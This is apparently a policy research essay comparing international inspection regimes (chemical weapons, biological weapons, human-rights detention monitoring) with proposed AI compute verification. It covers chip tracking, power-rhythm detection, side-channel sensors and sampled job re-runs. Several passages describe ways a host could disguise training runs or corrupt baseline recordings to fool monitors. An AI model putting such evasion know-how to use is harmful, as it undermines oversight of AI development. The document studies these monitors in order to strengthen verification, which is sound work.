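The OPCW's fact-finders reached Damascus on the day of those strikes and first entered the site in Douma a week later. That was longer than the 108 hours allowed in a challenge inspection, but Douma was a war zone, and the OPCW postponed the visit after a UN security team that went ahead to check the site came under fire.

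Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited OPCW inspectors back. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of more than 100 suspected locations and received over 50,000 pages of documents. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because it wasn't safe. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said they had been destroyed at a scrapyard in December. Syria promised to investigate. The cylinders may have been destroyed through confusion rather than to conceal them, but despite their access, inspectors could no longer tell exactly what had been in them.

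Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026, and inspectors verified in August that it had destroyed 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In July, OPCW members restored the voting rights they had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The Syrian Network for Human Rights noted that 19 of the 26 open questions about the old declaration were still unresolved in late June. The members seem to have rewarded cooperation without waiting for complete answers, which is probably wise if they want other new governments to disclose hidden weapons.

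Elsewhere, states have mostly used technical assistance visits, in which a government invites the OPCW onto its territory. Britain did so after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and Ukraine has had three visits, which found a riot control agent in battlefield samples. These visits are easy to accept because the host is the victim, but they don't give inspectors access to the suspect's laboratories.

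OPCW staff cannot start an investigation without a request from a state. When allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war reached the organisation, the Director-General told the Council that staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" and that no state had made a sufficiently substantiated request. Leklem and Maheshwari propose letting unusual computing patterns trigger an AI inspection, which would remove the need for a state to make an accusation. The chemical weapons record is the best argument for their proposal, but governments that never accuse one another would have to agree to it first.

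### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add them. The last draft, in 2001, would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories. An international body would have visited a selection of these sites and investigated suspicious ones.

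The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". He also said it would not improve verification, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ and clean up quickly. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating would have required more monitoring than the host would tolerate.

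Both parts of the objection had some basis. American drug companies opposed routine visits because a sample of a production strain could give a competitor the results of years of work. Defence secrets were also at stake. The *New York Times* revealed that September that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial parts, to learn what an enemy could do. Officials called the work defensive. An inspector might have struggled to confirm that, and a rival would have had no interest in confirming it. AI developers do something similar when they test how well their models can hack or help to make weapons.

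Unlike drug companies, chemical companies pressed the US Senate to approve the treaty and had helped design its inspections. They also had a commercial reason to support it, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The AI equivalent would be a rule that members sell advanced chips only to other members, which would give companies a similar reason to want their government to accept inspection.

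### How national laws narrow a treaty

Legislators usually have to pass a law before inspectors can enter private property. These laws are useful evidence of how much intrusion a country will accept, because the legislators knew that inspectors would visit companies in their own constituencies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex requires a host state to allow the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that a workplace safety inspector generally needs a warrant if the owner objects. This "administrative" warrant is easy to get because the inspector need only show that the site was chosen under a reasonable general plan, without any evidence of wrongdoing there.

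Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, American officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse without a reason. They can then get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause and a sworn statement describing the place and what they expect to find there. Access is therefore harder to get when another state has alleged a violation. A state that keeps its request for a challenge inspection vague to protect its sources would also weaken the American government's case for a warrant.

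Owners have other protections. The government must pass on written notice of a routine inspection to the owner within six hours if it can, but it chooses when to give notice of a challenge inspection. Staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not accompany the inspectors, presumably because companies feared that a treaty inspection would lead to a fine. Companies can also sue the US government for damages if an inspector leaks their secrets.

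Two provisions of US law go beyond what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. One lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and the other bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. The treaty's annex lets a host protect secrets during an inspection, but not refuse one. If a president used the power to refuse, the United States would be breaking the treaty, and its domestic law would be no defence. Because samples cannot leave the country, other members have to trust American laboratories to test them.

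Congress gave nuclear inspectors somewhat easier access in the 2006 law that implements the Additional Protocol. Owners can refuse consent, but an administrative warrant is enough to override a refusal. If the IAEA asks for access at two hours' notice during a visit, officials need neither consent nor a warrant where the Fourth Amendment allows. Congress was stricter about environmental samples, which can reveal much about weapons work. The president must first report to Congress that the sampling is needed to help the IAEA detect secret activity in countries without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance.

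Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, by contrast, a minister signs an authorisation that gives inspectors whatever rights of entry the convention provides. Police can help the inspectors, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence. A company cannot challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. The minister must also report to Parliament every year on declarations, inspections and licences, most recently in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

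| | US law, chemical inspections | US law, Additional Protocol | British law, chemical inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the owner objects | Administrative warrant for routine visits, criminal warrant for challenges | Administrative warrant | Ministerial authorisation is enough |
| National security | The president may refuse an inspection | Excludes activities of direct national security significance | No separate right of refusal, though the minister must sign |
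| Samples | May not leave the country | Need a presidential report to Congress | Treaty rules apply |

Britain and the United States are both democracies with strong property rights and nuclear secrets, and both joined the treaty. The American restrictions therefore reflect American constitutional law and the Senate's bargaining power more than any general limit on what a free country can accept. No court or president has had to apply the restrictions on challenge inspections, because no country has requested one.

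The American law was also late. The convention took effect in April 1997, but the Commerce Department did not issue its inspection rules until 30 December 1999, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and inspectors first visited American chemical plants in 2000. If an AI treaty had a similar delay of 32 months, the largest training runs would grow about fortyfold before the first inspection, at the rate of computing growth that the UN advisory board reported.

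### Privately owned AI laboratories

If Congress copied the chemical weapons law for AI, inspectors could probably get into a declared data centre. If the company refused, the government could get an administrative warrant, because a treaty with a published rule for choosing sites would meet the standard for one. The company's objections might delay a visit by a day or two. A challenge inspection of an undeclared site would be much harder, since a magistrate would want evidence of a crime, and heavy electricity use or a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough.

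It isn't obvious whose consent an AI inspection would need. The chemical law refers to the owner of the premises, which made sense for a factory. But AI companies often rent their computing power, so the owner of the building could agree to an inspection while the tenant, whose model would be the most valuable property on the site, objected.

The right to sue is a further problem because the weights of a leading model might be worth billions of dollars, whereas damages for a leaked chemical process would be manageable. The host government would bear that risk, so its lawyers would want inspectors to see as little as possible.

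Licensing would avoid most of the argument over warrants. The rules for American nuclear plants require them to admit IAEA inspectors, so an owner accepts inspection when it applies for a licence. Congress could require a licence with the same condition for very large AI training runs. Without one, AI companies would have a strong argument that inspectors need a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four industries, including gun dealing and mining, as so heavily regulated that their owners can't expect privacy from inspectors.

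A licence would not remove the president's power to refuse inspections. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a president could cite such work to keep inspectors out of almost any leading laboratory. China could pass a law with the same exception, so American negotiators who wanted reliable access to Chinese laboratories would probably have to persuade Congress to leave it out of the American law.

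## The record of human-rights monitoring

Human-rights monitors examine how a government treats people under its control, a subject governments long regarded as their own affair, whereas weapons inspectors look for threats to other countries. The monitors' record is the main evidence of how much outside scrutiny states will accept of their conduct at home, and it would be the closest precedent if an AI agreement tried to cover domestic surveillance. In the most intrusive form of monitoring, foreign experts enter police cells without warning and talk to the detainees alone.

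### From written reports to invited experts

The mildest form of monitoring is a report that a state writes about itself. Nine UN committees each oversee a human-rights treaty, question governments about their reports and publish conclusions. They do this without visiting the country, but they also hear from critics. The Committee against Torture, which oversees the 1984 Convention against Torture, has an established practice of meeting non-governmental organisations, according to the UN's information service, UN Geneva (2026). The committee also asks states what they have done about its recommendations. In November 2025 its rapporteur listed replies from eleven states, including Finland, Kuwait and Türkiye (UN Geneva, 2025).

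In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another about their human-rights records. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, has run the review since 2008 and aims to examine every UN member about every five years. Any state can make recommendations, and the state under review chooses which to accept. For the first 17 years, every state eventually attended its review, though Israel missed its turn in January 2013 and appeared that October.

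On 7 November 2025 the United States did not attend its fourth Universal Periodic Review, and the UN Human Rights Council postponed the review to 2026. The US government had said that taking part would imply support for the Council, which it accused of failing to condemn the worst abusers. The review involved no visit and exposed no secrets, so the government was objecting to the Council rather than to intrusion.

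Some treaties also let individuals complain to a committee once they have tried their own country's courts. States accept this procedure separately from the treaty itself, and neither the United States nor China has done so for the torture convention. The committee cannot enforce its decisions, but a government that accepts complaints can no longer choose which cases outsiders examine.

Independent experts appointed by the Council go further and visit countries, but only by invitation, and they insist on private interviews. Manfred Nowak, then the UN's expert on torture, visited China in November 2005 after about ten years of requests and reported that security officials had tried to obstruct him. That same month, UN experts turned down an American invitation to the prison at Guantánamo Bay because they could not talk to detainees in private. The United States already allowed the International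 Committee of the Red Cross to hold private interviews there, on the understanding that its findings would stay confidential. A UN expert first visited the prison in February 2023.

### The right to visit any place of detention

Two treaties let monitors visit without an invitation. The *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) set up a committee to visit the Council of Europe's member states, which now number 46. Costa Rica proposed a worldwide version in 1991, and governments were still negotiating it when the UN Commission on Human Rights (2002) reported on the talks.

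The General Assembly adopted the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture in December 2002 by 127 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, arguing that the protocol's visits to places of detention conflicted with US constitutional rules on searches and were too intrusive for a federal system. Congress had raised similar concerns about chemical weapons inspectors four years earlier.

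The protocol created a UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which may visit any place where people "are or may be" held on a public authority's orders or with its consent (United Nations, *Convention against Torture (Optional Protocol)*, 2026). The words "or may be" cover a building that the government says is not a prison, the equivalent of an undeclared site.

| Question | European committee | UN subcommittee |
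|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Independent experts, one for each member state | 25 independent experts elected by the member states |
| Where may they go? | Any place where a public authority holds people | Any place where people are or may be held |
| How much notice? | The committee tells the government it is coming, then may go anywhere at any time | The subcommittee announces which countries it will visit, but not every site |
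| What may they see? | The whole site and relevant records, with private interviews | The same |
| Who can refuse? | The host, in exceptional cases such as national defence or an urgent interrogation | The host, temporarily, for urgent reasons such as national defence or serious disorder |
| What follows a refusal? | A public statement, if two thirds of the committee agree | A public statement or publication of the report by the Committee against Torture |

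Neither treaty allows reservations. A European government that objects to a visit must immediately discuss another way for the committee to do its work, and must meanwhile supply information about the detainee concerned. The detainee can be moved elsewhere for the interview, which resembles managed access because the committee gets its evidence without entering the sensitive building. An AI inspector could similarly examine computing records away from the data centre that produced them. But those records would contain only what somebody chose to log, so they might not contradict the government's account as a prisoner can.

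States let the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture into some very sensitive places. In 2025 it visited 74 prisons and 69 police sites, according to its *35th General Report* (2026), including the State Security Service's detention centre in Baku, Azerbaijan, and the anti-terrorism police in Ankara and Istanbul. The committee made 22 country visits that year, the most in its history, partly thanks to temporary extra funding.

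The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture covers more countries with less money. In 2024 it visited more than 170 places in eight countries and interviewed over 3,800 people, according to its *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025). UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026) recorded that it planned eight country visits for 2025 and could afford four. At four visits a year, it would visit each of its 96 member states once every 24 years on average. Even Sri Lanka, where allegations of torture persist, waited seven years for its second visit, in June 2026, according to the Tamil Guardian's *UN torture prevention body returns to Sri Lanka amid continued concerns*.

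To fill the gaps, the protocol requires each member to set up an independent monitoring body, but many are slow to do so. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, with national inspectors doing most of the work and international ones checking them, but rival states would have to trust each other's inspectors.

### Who joined, and what they publish

All 46 Council of Europe members belong to the European convention. The UN protocol reached 96 members when Bangladesh and Colombia joined (Scoop, *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*) and still had 96 in June 2026 (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *OPCAT 20th Anniversary Joint Statement*, 2026). That is about half the world's states, including Britain and France but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

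Reports under both systems stay confidential unless the government asks for publication. By the end of 2025, the European committee had sent 519 reports to current members of the Council of Europe, which had allowed it to publish all but 23. Twenty states have agreed in advance to publish every future report. Under the UN protocol, governments had released 58 of 95 reports by the end of 2025.

Russia is the exception in Europe. It joined the convention in 1998 and received 30 visits up to 2021, but it published only four of the 27 resulting reports. It kept the other 23 secret, as many as all 46 current members combined. The committee issued five public statements about Russia's lack of cooperation, according to the Council of Europe (2025). On 30 October 2025 Russia gave notice that it would leave the convention on 1 November 2026.

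Russia said it was withdrawing because the Council of Europe had blocked the election of a new Russian member to the committee, leaving Russia without a member since 2023, according to JURIST's *Russia withdraws from European Convention for the Prevention of Torture*. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Still, a nuclear power at odds with much of Europe admitted these monitors for 23 years, including during the war in Chechnya, in southern Russia.

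### Four visits that states obstructed

The UN subcommittee has suspended visits to four countries because officials stopped it from working.

| Country | What officials did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, September 2014 | Kept the team out of several sites and stopped it finishing its work at others | The team returned in April 2015 and got in |
| Ukraine, May 2016 | Refused access to suspected detention sites of the Security Service | The team returned in September 2016 and got in |
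| Rwanda, October 2017 | Blocked some sites and interfered with the confidentiality of interviews | The subcommittee cancelled the visit in 2018 |
| Australia, October 2022 | Refused entry to several sites and withheld documents | The subcommittee ended the visit in February 2023 |

Azerbaijan had promised a UN torture-monitoring team unrestricted access, but the team suspended its visit because of official obstruction, according to UN News' *Citing ‘official obstruction,’ UN body dealing with torture suspends Azerbaijan visit* (2014). Some members stayed behind to negotiate, and the head of the delegation met the deputy foreign minister. Seven months later, UN News' *During Azerbaijan visit, UN experts welcome 'unhindered access' to places of detention* reported that the obstruction had ended. Embarrassment and persistence seem to have been enough to change Azerbaijan's position.

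Ukraine refused the UN torture prevention team access to places where the team suspected that the Security Service was holding people (UN News Service, *Citing obstruction, UN torture prevention panel suspends Ukraine visit*, 2016). Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, so the service had real secrets to protect. The human-rights journalist Halya Coynash dismissed the service's explanations as "feeble excuses" (*Outrage as the Security Service shames Ukraine by blocking torture monitors*, 2016).

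The team finally saw the service's buildings between 5 and 9 September (University of Bristol, 2016). By then, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had reported that the service had quietly released at least 13 people from secret detention in Kharkiv. The subcommittee later wrote that it had the clear impression that officials had cleared some rooms to hide their use as cells. The delay of more than three months gave the service time to remove evidence, but the people it released could describe what had happened to them.

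The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture stopped its seven-day visit to Rwanda on the fifth day because it feared that officials would punish people who had talked to it, according to African Eye Report's *Prevention of Torture* (2017). The EastAfrican's *Rwanda clashes with UN agency after team terminates probe* (2017) reported that Rwanda accused the UN of bad faith and said it would "consider its options" on the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture. Rwanda told the Committee against Torture that the visit had ended early for lack of a "spirit of cooperation and dialogue", according to UN Geneva (2017). The subcommittee cancelled the mission the following year. Rwanda stayed in the protocol, and in 2024 the protocol's special fund approved a project there for the first time.

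Australia is the most surprising case, because it is a wealthy democracy that voluntarily ratified the protocol in December 2017. The refusals came mainly from two states, New South Wales, which kept the team out of its prisons and cells, and Queensland, which kept it out of psychiatric wards. Both were in dispute with the federal government over who would pay for the new monitoring. The subcommittee suspended the visit on 23 October 2022, citing blocked sites and missing documents, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022). Four months later it announced that it had ended the visit, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia* (2023). The federal government could not guarantee unrestricted access within a reasonable time, and Rwanda was the only other country whose visit the subcommittee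 had ended, according to the ACT Inspector of Correctional Services' *NPM Joint statement* (2024).

The refusal by New South Wales, which nobody seriously thought was guarding military secrets, shows that a national government can consent to inspection without being able to ensure that it happens. The United States is also a federation, and its states make many of the decisions about data centres there.

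### Xinjiang

China has not joined the protocol, so the subcommittee cannot demand entry to Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, visited in May 2022 after years of negotiating access, and said the trip "was not an investigation".

The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, minutes before High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet's term ended. Its staff had interviewed 40 former residents, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region, and had studied satellite images and Chinese government documents. They concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". They also described intrusive surveillance of the population.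 They could not establish how many people China had detained, a fairly typical limit of outside monitoring. China called the assessment disinformation.

Western governments then asked the Human Rights Council to debate the assessment. Their motion proposed no sanctions or further investigation, but on 6 October 2022 the Council rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all Muslim-majority countries, were among those voting against.

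The vote is a discouraging precedent for any AI regime that relies on a political body to act on its findings. The UN office had published detailed evidence against a major power, and there was no majority even for discussing it. The vote also suggests that China sees publicity as damaging. Before publication, Bachelet confirmed that about 40 states had signed a letter asking her not to release the assessment.

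### Whether monitoring changes what governments do

The effect of monitoring is hard to measure because better monitoring also uncovers more abuse. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss modelled how human-rights reports had become stricter over the decades. Standard scores showed little progress in governments' treatment of their people, but scores adjusted for the stricter reporting showed improvement. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem, since a rise in recorded violations could mean more cheating or better inspection.

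Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared the records of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 before and after the UN, campaigners or the news media criticised them. Governments often improved political rights after being criticised, but state violence frequently continued and sometimes got worse. Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments offer visible reforms and keep using violence where it is useful to them.

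Regular reporting looks more promising. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons examined states' dealings with the Committee against Torture and found that torture declined as a state went through more reviews. They think the reviews help mainly by giving local campaigners, journalists and legislators something to use against their own government. This requires a fairly open society, and it would probably do little about a classified AI project that campaigners don't know exists.

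For *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's research teams scored 16 countries over 30 years on detention practice, prosecution of torturers, complaints systems and monitoring, then compared the scores with the amount of torture. Detention practice mattered most, especially whether police informed families, let lawyers in and avoided unofficial cells. Prosecution came next, monitoring had a smaller positive effect, and complaints systems had no measurable effect. Unannounced visits and private interviews were among the features that made monitoring useful.

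None of this research is experimental, so governments that were already improving may have cooperated more with monitors. Carver and Handley's sample of 16 countries is also too small to separate the causes precisely. Visits probably help somewhat, and help more where domestic law already gives detainees some protection.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten analysed recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review. Governments criticised their strategic partners more gently, but states were more likely to accept criticism from a partner. An American complaint about a Chinese AI laboratory might therefore achieve less than a mild, private one from a government friendly to Beijing.

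### Why states accept such deep access

Part of the answer is that bad findings do a government little harm. Neither visiting body can impose sanctions, and a government can keep an embarrassing report secret. The visits also reveal little that a rival's armed forces could use. They show things like how a prison treats its inmates, and only one of the 170-odd places that the UN team entered in 2024 was a military facility. The transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore mild here.

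Confidentiality best explains why states accept some monitors and refuse others. Russia accepted visits for 23 years while keeping most of the reports unpublished. At Guantánamo, the United States allowed the Red Cross, which keeps its findings confidential, to interview detainees in private, but refused the same access to UN experts, who publish theirs. Secrecy is not essential everywhere, however, since most European governments now publish almost all the reports they receive.

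The military explanation is weaker. It partly fits Ukraine, where the security service resisted the monitors in wartime but admitted them a few months later, while the war continued. It doesn't fit Australia at all. Azerbaijan and Türkiye, neither known for openness, have let European monitors into security-police cells. Coe and Vaynman are probably right that places connected with internal security are risky to open, but a state may accept that risk when the visitors only check on the detainees and cannot easily pass what they see to an enemy.

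Weak penalties make it easier for states to join a monitoring treaty and also to refuse its inspectors. When Australia refused the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture full access to its places of detention, the main consequence was embarrassment. Most states still cooperate. By the end of 2025, the subcommittee had sent 95 reports and suspended four visits.

Several governments objected more to the monitors' legitimacy than to anything the monitors might see. Russia complained that it had no member on the European committee, Rwanda said the UN team had broken its own rules, and the United States called the Council biased. The United States and China would presumably each want their own nationals on an AI inspectorate and a say in how it worked.

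The conditions that make human-rights monitoring acceptable would be hard to reproduce for AI. Other countries lose little when Russia mistreats a prisoner, so they can tolerate a secret report and a visit every decade or two. If a rival trains a forbidden model, they may lose a great deal, so they would want the findings immediately and expect somebody to act on them. A government that admits inspectors to its prisons could easily refuse AI inspectors on those terms.

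## Engineering studies of what AI inspectors would have to see

How much intrusion an AI agreement has to demand depends partly on how much inspectors need to see to do their job. Most engineering work on this has been theoretical, but in 2026 a few engineers tried their methods on real hardware.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how governments could locate AI chips, rule out large training runs on known chips, and confirm the results of tests on a model. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. They assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement and that some would use a state's full resources to cheat. Most of the methods needed years of development, but inspectors with physical access to data centres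 could often do without the missing technology. A treaty signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed once the methods were ready.

For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and studied only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They described six "layers", each of which might verify compliance alone: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation. Cheaters could probably evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

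*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) outlines a scheme with special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse secrets without revealing them. The newest general study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), is by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers. They divide verification methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more testing with public authorities and companies.

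The table lists seven demands, from least to most intrusive. These researchers wrote much more about where inspectors would go than about who could refuse them, so the answers about refusal are inferred from how each method works.

| Demand | Who inspects? | Where? | How much notice? | What may they see or copy? | Who can refuse? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | International staff or the rival's officials | Declared data centres, chip factories | Days for visits, none for cameras | Numbers, types and locations of chips | The host | The count stays unconfirmed |
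| Rule out a large training run | Sensors, and staff who maintain them | Power and network cables at declared sites | None, as monitoring is continuous | Power readings, network traffic in coded form | The host, by disconnecting a sensor | An immediate alarm |
| Re-run sampled jobs | Computers that both sides trust | A shared secure facility | Inspectors choose after the job has run | Whether the result matches the record | The host, by withholding a record | The chip time counts as unexplained |
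| Test a model's abilities | Testers whom both sides accept | Secure computers, probably the host's | Agreed before each test | Test results, but not the model weights | The host or the developer | The model stays unapproved |
| Watch models in use | Automated filters, with people reviewing alerts | Every site that runs the model | None | Users' requests and the model's answers | The host or the company | The site loses its approval |
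| Check research, code and staff | Resident auditors and interviewers | Laboratories, offices, work devices | From permanent presence to surprise searches | Code, plans, documents, testimony | The host, courts, the staff themselves | Suspicion, or a demand for a search |
| Cover small clusters and mobile devices | Mostly national inspectors | Ordinary commercial buildings, military equipment | Little or none | Electricity records, rooms, software | Owners, courts, armed forces | A warrant, or a permanent gap |

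### Locating and counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study, from March 2026, describes them visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Nuclear accountancy is the closest precedent, but chips are easier to audit than plutonium because they come in whole units, so a shortfall can't be a measurement error.

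Better engineering could make many of these visits unnecessary. A chip could show its rough location by answering signals from several servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. It would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could send the same answers from somewhere else, and today's chips were not designed to resist a determined state.

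Counting declared chips does not show whether a state has declared all of them, a problem the IAEA also faced in Iraq. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but had identified facilities housing only 15% of them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million are probably traceable too, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for.

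Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. One satellite-image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state was actively hiding it.

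Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so most of the intrusion would fall on a handful of factories, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States and China might find that easier to accept than inspections at home. But factory tracking covers only new chips, so inspectors would have to find existing ones another way.

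### Ruling out a large hidden training run

An inspector who knows where the chips are must next find out what they are doing. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and each does 4×10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed at a common level of precision. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on all of them would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 4×10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

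If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time, a cheating host has the equivalent of 5,000 chips left, and the same run would take about 580 days. That time depends heavily on the size of the run, and the strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from four proposals range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>.

| Size of the run | On all 100,000 chips | On the unaccounted 5% |
|---|---|---|
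| 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 days | 58 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 580 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 290 days | 16 years |

Whether 580 days is slow enough to deter cheating depends on how fast AI is advancing elsewhere. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimated how long a training run can be before a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. At today's pace the limit is about four and a half months, so a 580-day run would be pointless. Under a treaty that slowed chips and research, Parshall puts the limit at about two years, so the same run would be worth starting. An effective treaty would thus make slow cheating more attractive. To stop a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations from finishing within two years, inspectors would have to account for all but about 40 of the 100,000 chips.

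Power use is a promising way to detect large training runs. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a method that searches for the training rhythm in readings from a single meter for the whole site. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

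Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but after a day the method still detected 87% of the runs that used it. In a small-scale test, this disguise needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the 580-day run above, that run would take about three years.

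These results come from simulated data because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. A meter also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so some legitimate bulk processing would trigger it. Still, a meter on the main power cable is one of the least intrusive inspection devices. It shows how busy a site is and when, which a rival might find useful, but nothing about the models inside.

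Sensors on individual chips can give inspectors more information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. They trained their software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach in which inspectors record only the chip's permitted work and a monitor later flags anything that looks different.

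Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted work, the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 270,000 false alarms a day. A real regime would need a way to combine readings before accusing anyone. Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model.

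The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the host's own machines. If they accidentally leave out some kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant false alarms and they notice the mistake. If the host corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all. Inspectors would therefore need close access at the start, when trust is lowest, so that they could stay outside later.

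The nearest precedent for AI inspections is the American post at the gate of the missile factory in Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that would leave inspectors with less to check. A data centre could wire its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions in text, but the slow connections would prevent efficient large-scale training. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but would not need to see any code. However, the host would lose the ability to do permitted large-scale training there, and better methods of spreading training across slow connections would weaken the limit.

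### Re-running sampled jobs

Inspectors can use logs to check what the sensors cannot detect. The host records every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If 5% of the logged jobs are false, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>) of finding at least one. The total number of jobs hardly affects this chance, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one. Rarer cheating takes many more checks to catch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching false entries that made up 0.1% of the records.

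These odds apply only to jobs in the log. The sample cannot include a job the host never recorded, so inspectors also need sensors to confirm that the logged jobs account for all of the chips' activity. They should sample by chip time rather than by job, because a forbidden run on 5% of the chips might be one entry among 10,000, and a check of 59 randomly chosen entries would have about a 0.6% chance of including it.

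Re-running a job requires the host's code, data and often its model weights, so it has to happen somewhere neither side can steal them. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order". The closest precedent is chemical sample analysis that reports only whether a substance is present or absent. Congress has banned sending those samples abroad, and if it did the same for code, data and weights, the parties would have to build such a facility in the United States. China would presumably want one on its territory too.

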